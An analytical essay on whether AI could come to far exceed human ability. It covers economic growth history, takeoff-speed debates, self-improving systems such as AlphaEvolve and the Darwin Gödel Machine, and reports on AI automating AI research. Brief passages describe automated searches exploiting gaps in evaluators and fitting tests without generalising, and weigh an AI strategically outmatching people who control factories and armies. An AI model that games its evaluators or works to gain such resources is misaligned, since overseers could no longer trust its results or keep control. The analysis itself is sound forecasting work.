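This can't go on forever. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed since the 1960s, as richer people chose to have fewer children. According to Open Philanthropy, a funder that has studied long-run growth, Kremer combined such a theory with population figures going back a million years. His version allows for the recent slowdown.

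Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas after the last ice age, which cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the larger population of Europe, Asia and Africa. By about 1500, the larger regions generally had denser populations and more advanced technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out long before. This supports his theory, but there were only five regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. The theory works less well within Eurasia, since Britain industrialized before China, which had many times more people.

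If Kremer is right, farming and industry were stretches of one accelerating curve, and there are no transitions to extrapolate. A sudden switch between modes doesn't describe Britain's growth well. By one set of estimates, its output grew about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, doubling roughly every 115 years, which is far faster than Hanson's farming mode and far slower than his industry mode.

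Hanson fitted a curve like Kremer's to his own data. Its average error was 10%, compared with 1.7% for his three modes, and it reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and the simplest accelerating curve has two, so we should expect his model to fit better whether or not the modes are real.

The deeper problem is the quality of the data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the sources of the early numbers and concluded that many are little better than guesses. He accepts that growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks the evidence for earlier periods is too poor to show whether growth rose smoothly with population, as Kremer's theory requires.

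Hanson gives only two population figures for the time before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. These alone imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years, close to the one he gives for hunting. His source for them concluded only that genetic evidence "cannot reject" steady growth, which is much weaker than showing that growth was steady.

Bad data affect Hanson's forecast less than Kremer's theory, though. If there were 50,000 people at the start, hunters took about 376,000 years to double, and the forecast for the next mode falls from about nine days to just under six. This fivefold error in the starting population has much less effect than adding or removing a transition. Kremer's theory depends on how growth rates changed between 10,000 BC and 1500, and those rates are unknown.

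A commenter on Garfinkel's post, who had built his own model, explains why better statistics may not settle the matter. Researchers often say that output follows some curve plus an error, without saying what kinds of error are likely. Any curve then fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, because the error can account for whatever the curve misses. To choose between curves, researchers need to specify the likely errors, and for prehistory that is another guess.

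Neither view gives us much reason to rule out another acceleration. Open Philanthropy argues that growth has sped up a great deal over history, and that 120 years of steady growth aren't enough to show it will never speed up again. But we can accept this without knowing whether the next acceleration would resemble the last.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about how to use this record. They agreed that something dramatic might happen, but disagreed about what kind of reasoning could predict what it would be.

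Hanson argued that it is easy to invent a new theory of how progress works and hard to tell whether it is any good. He thought we should test ideas on many familiar cases before applying them to the distant future, which we know very little about. He therefore preferred to start with concepts that people had already tested this way, such as those from economists' studies of how innovations spread and why firms rarely keep a discovery to themselves.

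He thought Yudkowsky's account of optimization failed this test. He called it "meta-level determinism", meaning that changes in the process doing the improving largely determine how fast everything else improves. On his reading, Yudkowsky ranked natural selection and human culture as the greatest changes, followed by cells and sex in biology and by writing and science in human history. If the account were right, the growth rate of abilities should have jumped most with natural selection and human culture.

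Hanson found little sign of this. He said the arrival of human culture is barely noticeable in the fossil record beside its most dramatic events, such as the first cells, eukaryotes and animals. In the economic record, the speed-ups that came with humans, farming and industry look about equally large, although Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the first should be much larger. Hanson also thought it more plausible that farming led to writing than the reverse, since few early farmers could read and the texts contained little about growing food.

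The fossil test isn't very fair. Culture is so recent that most of its effects wouldn't show up in rocks yet, and Hanson admitted that the fossil record is poor. His objection about farming is stronger. If we can use a theory to identify important changes only in hindsight, we can't use it to predict the next one.

Yudkowsky replied that trends continue only while their causes do. If twenty kitchens each took a builder about six weeks, the twenty-first probably will too, because the builder, the tools and the work are much the same. He thought the great transitions were different because each one changed the causes behind the trend. He imagined two observers who had watched the universe up to the first humans but had never seen intelligence. The more cautious one, judging by the past, would expect these new animals to change the world about as slowly as natural selection had, and would be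 completely wrong.

This is as good a reason not to trust premise 4 as it is not to trust Hanson's nine or sixteen days. If each transition changes the rules, we can't infer the size of the next gap from the size of the human one. The next gap might be far larger or hardly exist. Yudkowsky doesn't need the pattern to continue, because he argues from what a self-improving system could do. Anyone who argues from the series itself can't use his reply to Hanson without undermining their own argument.

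Hanson's method doesn't fully meet his own standard either. Economists have tested ideas about innovation on thousands of firms and many countries, but only within the industrial mode. The claim that new modes speed up growth a hundredfold or more rests on two transitions, or three if we include brain size, and Hanson fitted his model to those same transitions.

### What evolution was selecting for

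The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that humans pulled away from chimpanzees suddenly by evolutionary standards, but thinks this was because of what evolution had been selecting for. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he points out that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and had young in a forest, rather than ones that were good at technology, science or passing on culture. A few simple changes that selection had not yet favoured could therefore have made them far better at technology.

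If nobody has ever insulated a house, one weekend of work may halve the heating bill, but a second will save much less. On Christiano's account, human ancestors similarly got the easy gains all at once when selection began to reward these skills. AI developers have wanted useful machines from the start, so they should already have taken most of the easy gains at each stage. He therefore expects the usefulness of AI to grow fairly smoothly.

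He adds that humans and chimpanzees differ much less in how well they do the things chimpanzees evolved to do. He also considers the objection that evolution was always selecting for fitness, and that humans are extremely fit. He replies that natural selection doesn't favor traits because they will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation something that will benefit the whole species.

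But developers don't always aim at the right thing. They train language models to predict text and then to do well on tasks they can score, and some important abilities may be only loosely related to either. Christiano himself says that features nobody is trying to improve can change very quickly. If developers paid little attention to how well AI systems learn from each other, for example, a small change might greatly improve that ability, much as it did in human ancestors.

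His argument is also about how suddenly a gap opens, not how wide it becomes. A system that gets 50% better every year, on some useful measure, never makes a sudden leap, but after ten years it is nearly 58 times as good. If Christiano is right, the history of apes is a poor guide to the pace of AI, and people would probably see a large gap coming. But the gap could still be as large as Vinge expects.

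### One species and one case

Growth modes have a more basic weakness as evidence for premise 4. Farming and industry changed how fast people produced things without changing the people themselves very much. These transitions opened gaps in control and knowledge only between societies of the same species, and those that fell behind could catch up, as Japan did.

Hanson's table lists the arrivals of humans, farming and industry as speed-ups of roughly the same size, but only the first put one kind of creature far above another. So even if we knew that growth would speed up by another factor of 150, we couldn't tell whether AI would surpass people as far as people surpass chimpanzees, or only as far as factory owners surpassed farmers.

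Output is also a strange measure of ability for most of this period. Hanson assumes that nearly everyone lived near subsistence, so his estimates of early output mostly track population. If the number of hunters doubled and their spears stayed the same, measured output would double, even though no hunter could do anything new.

The gap between animals and humans is therefore the only example we have of such a large gap. We can learn little from one case, as Laplace's rule of succession shows. The rule estimates a probability from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. If we count human culture as the only new process so far, there has been one large gap in one trial, and the chance of another next time is 2/3. If we count all eight major transitions and say that only the last opened such a gap, the chance is 2/10. If we add farming and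 industry as trials without such a gap, it is 2/12. The estimate depends mostly on which events we count, and the rule doesn't determine that.

We also see this case only because it succeeded, as with Yudkowsky's lucky lockpickers. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examine this problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Imagine a thousand planets on which animals learn to copy each other's skills. On 999 of them nothing much follows, and on one the animals develop language and science. Everybody who writes about evolutionary transitions lives on that one planet. They see one success in one trial and may estimate the chance at 2/3, when it is one in a thousand.

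Shulman and Bostrom asked whether the evolution of intelligence shows that engineers can build it, and found that the answer depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose we start with equal confidence in two theories, one in which the human leap happens on every suitable planet and one in which it happens on one in a thousand. Some philosophers hold that our existence favours the first theory because it implies a thousand times as many observers, so we should be about 99.9% confident in it. Others say that both theories lead us to expect observers who look back on a successful leap, so we should stay at 50%.

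Some evidence avoids this problem. Mills and colleagues note that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably a tiny marine worm, so octopuses must have become clever separately. People would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses could solve puzzles, so octopuses are fair evidence that evolution can produce problem-solving animals more than once. But octopuses haven't built up technology over generations, so we can't infer from them how likely the human leap was.

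The fact that the leap happened only once also doesn't show that it was extremely unlikely. Mills and colleagues suggest that the first species to make it may have stopped others from following, for instance if modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. They also argue that an industrial civilisation tens of millions of years ago might have left no trace that geologists could recognise today, though they have no evidence that there was one.

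Observer selection affects the industrial transition much less, because people were already speculating about humanity's future before it began. Economic history therefore supplies less biased cases, but they aren't evolutionary transitions. The only relevant evolutionary case is the transition from other animals to humans, which every observer was bound to see.

Those who argue for a large gap can reply that one case is sometimes enough to support a prediction. After a single nuclear test in July 1945, physicists had good reason to think that another bomb of the same design would work, because they knew why the first one had exploded and how its power depended on the material and design. But nobody yet understands that well how humans came to surpass other animals.

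## Whether AI development speeds itself up

Past transitions are evidence about AI only if AI is a new process (premise 3). The main reason to think it is one is recursive self-improvement.

People use that term in different ways. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, observe that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that no longer needs people (METR, 2026). In the loosest sense, such feedback is not new. Smiths have used iron tools to make better iron tools for thousands of years, and engineers have long used computers to design computers. So premise 3 depends on how strong the feedback is and how much of the work people still do.

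### Copying, training and selection

Developers try out variants of a language model, most of which never reach the public. At least superficially, this looks a lot like selection. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

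During a single training run, the training program compares the model's prediction with the text that came next, calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. This calculation finds a useful change without trying out the alternatives, whereas in bacteria only survival or death shows whether a mutation helps.

Inheritance also works differently in AI than in biology. Anyone who has a trained model's parameters can copy them exactly, so a million copies can all start with everything the original learned. But developers often train a new generation from scratch, reusing the previous generation's code, data and training methods but not its parameters. This is more like cultural inheritance than genetic inheritance.

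Finally, engineers design their variants, as people often do elsewhere in culture. The important change for premise 3 would be AI systems proposing and judging the variants. Two systems from 2025 show how far this had progressed by then.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure:

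1. A human programmer writes instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program the system produces.
2. AlphaEvolve picks programs from its database and puts them in a prompt for a language model, which suggests changes.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the changed programs.
4. The best programs that give correct results go into the database, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

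If AlphaEvolve always worked from the single best program, it could get stuck on a design that no small change improves. So it keeps a variety of programs, for example by running several separate populations, or by saving the best short program as well as the best long one.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the language model generates the mutations and the evaluator is the "fitness function". This is Müller and colleagues' breeder scenario, except that the source of mutations can read code.

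DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing power. The most relevant result for the argument about AI was that AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. It made a piece of code used in the training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

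So an AI system sped up the making of its successor, but only slightly. The 23% gain in that code cut training time by just 1% because the code was a small part of training. Even if ten more generations each saved another 1%, training would take only about 10% less time.

People still chose the problems and wrote the evaluators, which is difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematics spent many months refining their set-ups, because they noticed what they had failed to specify only after seeing the results. A search like this will exploit any gap between what the evaluator rewards and what the mathematician wanted.

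The method is easy to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Many groups can now automate much of the search for any research problem whose answers can be scored quickly and reliably, though many important problems have no such score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

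It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the ordinary code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent edits this code to make a new agent, which then has to solve a set of programming tasks. Working agents go into an archive. In each round, the system picks agents from the archive to produce new ones in the same way. A mediocre agent can stay in the archive and later become the ancestor of a very good one.

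The developers reported that the agents' score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%, and that their score on a second test, Polyglot, rose from about 14% to 31%. The agents had added better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to produce several solutions and choose between them. The system relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at fixing other people's code also gets better at fixing its own. That is reasonable for small repairs, but less so for thinking of a new kind of agent.

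The language model stayed the same, so the improvement was, in Yudkowsky's terms, more like the invention of writing than like a better brain. People also supplied the programming tasks, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) notes that the system couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

Later systems have removed some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants as well as by its own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 successor that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This is closer to Yudkowsky's optimizer that rewrites all of itself, but someone still has to train a better language model for the agent.

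### When each improvement speeds up the next

Suppose AI systems did all the research needed to improve AI software, and the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Better software would let the same machines run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the software faster. But further improvements would get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that progress could plausibly keep accelerating under these conditions.

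A simple model shows what this depends on. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Here, doubling software quality means that the same machines do twice as much research per day. Each doubling of quality then takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the one before, but the researchers doing it work twice as fast. So it takes

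2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

times as long.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Years for ten doublings, if the first takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 24.6 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 |

If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. That can't happen, so something would have to change before then. If r is 0.8, progress slows down but never stops, whereas the reaction in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile levels off when k is below 1.

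Nobody has measured r directly. Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a very similar quantity, the return to research, by comparing how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort grow. According to a 2024 estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so algorithmic efficiency triples. Research effort has grown at about the same rate, since AI companies' staff and their computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. This puts r at about 1, on the border between slowing down and speeding up.

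Small changes in the data would move r above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues also list two other estimates of efficiency growth: a factor of only 2.5 a year at the largest scale, and a factor of ten a year when every stage of development is included. With effort still tripling each year, the first gives an r of about 0.8 and the second about 2.1. We therefore can't tell from current estimates of r whether progress would speed up, even if AI did all the research.

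### What the simple model leaves out

The model treats research as only thinking, but AI researchers also need computers to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether extra thought can replace extra experiments, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

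Training also needs computing power, and some improvements work well only in very large models. Without more hardware, AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms that no existing machine was big enough to run. But researchers may have found so many methods suited to large models because they expected larger machines every year. With fixed hardware, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size.

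AI might speed up some kinds of research and not others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the rest. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out another delay. An AI system can't benefit from a better training method until someone has used it to train a new system, which takes time. He shows that progress can approach infinity at a particular date only if the time between generations of systems quickly shrinks towards zero. If every generation took at least three months, there could be no more than four a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each generation could be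 a bigger improvement than the last, but progress would remain finite at any given date.

The model leaves out some things that would speed progress up. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, data and staff. This feedback is already happening and could continue even if r were below 1. It is slower than rewriting software because it requires building factories and power stations. It can also meet resistance, as when local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

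### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Almost everything we know about how much AI contributes to AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems as of May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

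Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people are known to misjudge how much AI helps them. A 2025 METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

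Anthropic's tests of research ability are more informative than counts of lines of code. In one test, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the starting program had a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic says we shouldn't read these numbers as gains in real training. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is a better guide to how much improvement is still possible in a system that engineers have already tuned.

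In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, as we would expect if the agents had found what worked on the test but not what works in general.

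Choosing what to do next seems harder for AI. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a bad choice, and asked models to suggest a better step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, but these results don't show that they generally choose better than researchers.

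OpenAI's account is similar. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent can run for eight hours without achieving much, and, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace.

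Other figures in the same report suggest how much the agents still depend on people. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired many more computers, so we can't tell how much of the increase the agents caused.

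OpenAI expects computing power to limit progress more as other obstacles disappear, and an episode in August supports this. New security rules restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, and the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly found other uses for about 85% of the freed computing power, so they evidently already had many experiments they lacked the computing power to run.

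### From faster tasks to faster progress

In July 2026, a month after *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic published a safety assessment of a new model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic concluded that the model was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers, and that it did not cross the company's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. These findings are self-reported too, but Anthropic sells its models and has little obvious reason to understate what they can do.

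The two publications are compatible, because the slower parts of a project still limit its overall speed. Anthropic has already noticed that human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code so quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how large AI's effect on research would have to be to produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

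They estimate that gaining one point on the index takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If r is about 1, that efficiency gain takes roughly 15% more research effort. So a one-point gain can supply the extra effort needed for the next point only if it makes researchers at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

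They then compare this with what seems to have happened. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic had in February 2025, when AI may not have been helping programmers at all. If staff were right that they had become four times as productive, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 is about 4), which falls short of the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, each point added about 4%.

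This is the best available calculation, but its result depends on r. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the twofold gain still wouldn't be.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first ten points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times. Each of the last six would then have added about 18%, above even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find them much more useful than before.

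METR's researchers, two of whom helped write the paper, say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. Forecasts vary widely. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, while highly accurate forecasters gave 8%. The study measured progress by growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

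Even if Clark is right, there might be no explosion. If AI systems built their successors alone but each improvement was much harder than the last, r would be below 1 and progress would slow down. Progress could also accelerate while people still made the important decisions, if AI made each person productive enough. Premise 3 requires only that people lose their role, since a process that runs without people is new even if it is slow. The idea that AI will soon far surpass people also requires acceleration.

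AI companies could do a lot to settle whether AI development speeds itself up. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances came from AI. The most useful evidence would come from giving some research teams a more capable model than others and measuring how much more they discovered.

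Even a strong feedback loop might improve only some abilities. An AI system can check its own answers in programming and much of mathematics, so it can practise there without human feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in fields like these is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy. AI might therefore improve much faster at the skills that speed up AI research than at running a hospital.

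The feedback model also has no upper limit, so we can't use it to predict where progress would end. With r at 1.2, software becomes about a thousand times better in just over six years, and with r at 0.8 it takes about 25. If a thousandfold improvement were the limit, both cases would end with equally good software.

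## How far machines can exceed human ability

However fast AI improves, it can surpass people only as far as there is room above human ability. That room depends partly on the kind of advantage machines have. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three kinds: a machine could think faster than people, consist of many minds working together, or think better.

### Speed, copies and quality

Speed is the machine advantage with the clearest physical basis. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Optical cables carry signals at about 200,000 kilometres a second, while the fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second. That doesn't make machines think millions of times faster, because billions of neurons work at once, and a large language model may need hundreds of billions of calculations to produce one word.

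Machines are already much faster than humans at writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters at changing people's minds by text. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, with a delay of less than a second.

A trained model is a file, so it is easy to copy. A connection that carries 100 billion bits a second can copy a model with a trillion one-byte parameters in 80 seconds, whereas a person needs about twenty years to grow up and learn a profession. Running the copies costs more than making them, because they need chips and electricity. Brains are much cheaper to run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* assumes that a brain uses 20 watts, so 90 minutes of human thought uses about 0.6 cents of electricity.

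Large groups also have to coordinate. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand form 499,500. Copies of a model can read each other's notes far faster than people can, so they should lose less time to coordination. In September 2026, OpenAI used a large swarm of agents on a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's account, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

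Quality of thought is harder to explain physically. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy from a few meals, while a computer can fill a warehouse and store whole books word for word. But more memory doesn't guarantee better ideas, and nobody knows exactly which changes would. A practical test for a difference in quality is whether more time or more people could make up for it. A slow typist can produce as much as a fast one by working longer, but a thousand weak chess players voting on each move can't match a grandmaster.

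Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog suggests that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is at least partly one of quality of thinking. Evidence that machines are faster or more numerous than people is therefore not yet evidence of that kind of gap, though it may be evidence of a large gap in knowledge or control.

### The room left in chess

Vinding uses chess to question the idea that the best humans are barely above beginners on the scale of possible ability. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If a player's rating is d points lower than the opponent's, the expected score per game is

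1 / (1 + 10<sup>d/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A deficit of 700 points gives 1/(1 + 10<sup>1.75</sup>), or about 1.7%. Vinding puts an early beginner at 300, cites Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882 as the highest human rating, and quotes estimates that a perfect player would have a rating of about 3600.

| Weaker player | Stronger player | Deficit | Weaker player's expected score |
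|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (300) | Carlsen (2882) | 2,582 | About 1 point in 2.9 million games |
| Expert (2100) | Carlsen (2882) | 782 | 1.1% |
| Carlsen (2882) | Estimated ceiling (3600) | 718 | 1.6% |

In chess, the distance from beginner to champion is more than three times the distance from champion to ceiling. Vinding adds that computers needed over four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating the world champion. So the range of human ability is wide, and the best players are fairly near the ceiling.

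The ceiling on chess ratings is uncertain. The strongest programs have been rated around 3600 or slightly higher on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, so either they are almost perfect or the estimate of the ceiling was too low. These ratings come from games that volunteers run between programs, so they aren't on quite the same scale as Carlsen's. Because well-played games usually end in draws, even a perfect player can't be rated far above a nearly perfect one.

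A gap that looks small on this scale can still be decisive. With an expected score of 1.6%, Carlsen might draw three games in a hundred and lose the other 97. If people had to compete with AI for something important, it would matter little that beginners would do even worse.

Vinding acknowledges that chess doesn't represent all abilities. Its board and rules never change, and a win is the best possible result. In science, a discovery can make new kinds of work possible, as the transistor did, and nobody knows of a best possible result. That suggests machines could exceed people by more in science than in chess. But scientists can rarely practise in simulation as game programs do.

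The outcome of a strategic contest also depends on what each side starts with. A good club chess player with an extra queen and two extra rooks can beat a perfect opponent. People currently control the factories, power stations and armies, so an AI could be the better strategist and still lose, at least until it acquired some of these.

### Tests with a highest score

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has nearly reached the top of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the testing organisation ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before the launch and says humans can solve all the games.

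Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in the other harness, which uses features OpenAI designed so that the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier steps and condenses long histories. In that harness, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

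TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness, because Astra's score came from a different harness. OpenAI had already reported on Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the one used for Astra seems fairer for comparing it with people, since human players can remember their recent thoughts.

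ARC Prize also found that, in OpenAI's preferred set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So it learned unfamiliar games from less experience than most people need. But the people were ordinary members of the public, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone, but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

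In about a year, AI systems went from solving almost none of the problems on a research-level mathematics test to solving almost all of them. The research organisation Epoch AI released the test, FrontierMath Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

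METR's "time horizon" is a measure of AI ability that isn't capped at 100%. METR records how long tasks take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview three years later. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks would help, but this method can't measure success at tasks no person can do, because they have no human completion time.

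None of these tests could easily detect a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees. The test given to Ayumu, the chimpanzee who remembered numerals so well, didn't reveal that gap either, because it included nothing that only people could do. Similarly, a near-perfect score on a human test shows that a machine has reached the level of the people who took or wrote it, but not how much further it could go.

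### Why the debaters lost

Persuasion is a more revealing test because the AI systems were far from the top of the scale. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. They compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by about 8 points, compared with about 13 for the AI systems. The AI systems were clearly more persuasive, but the debaters had nearly two-thirds as much effect, even though the scale would have allowed AI to move people by 30 points.

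The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters wrote slightly longer messages with more facts, but didn't become significantly more persuasive. When the researchers instead limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

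In this experiment, AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume rather than better arguments. Coaching helped so little because, while Go players can learn a machine's best moves, no coach can teach a debater to write 300 words in a second. However, an AI with better arguments might need more than 51 words to make them, so the length limit may have hidden some difference in quality.

The size of the gap also depends on what we measure. In another experiment in the study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to a charity. A difference of a few points in opinion may therefore lead to a much larger difference in what people do. Still, all the conversations were in text, and some of the canvassers might have done better in person.

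### Proofs that people can check but couldn't find

Open problems in mathematics are an even better test, because no person has solved them. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results from an unreleased model. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, 372 copies working in parallel could produce in an afternoon what would take one copy about 46 days.

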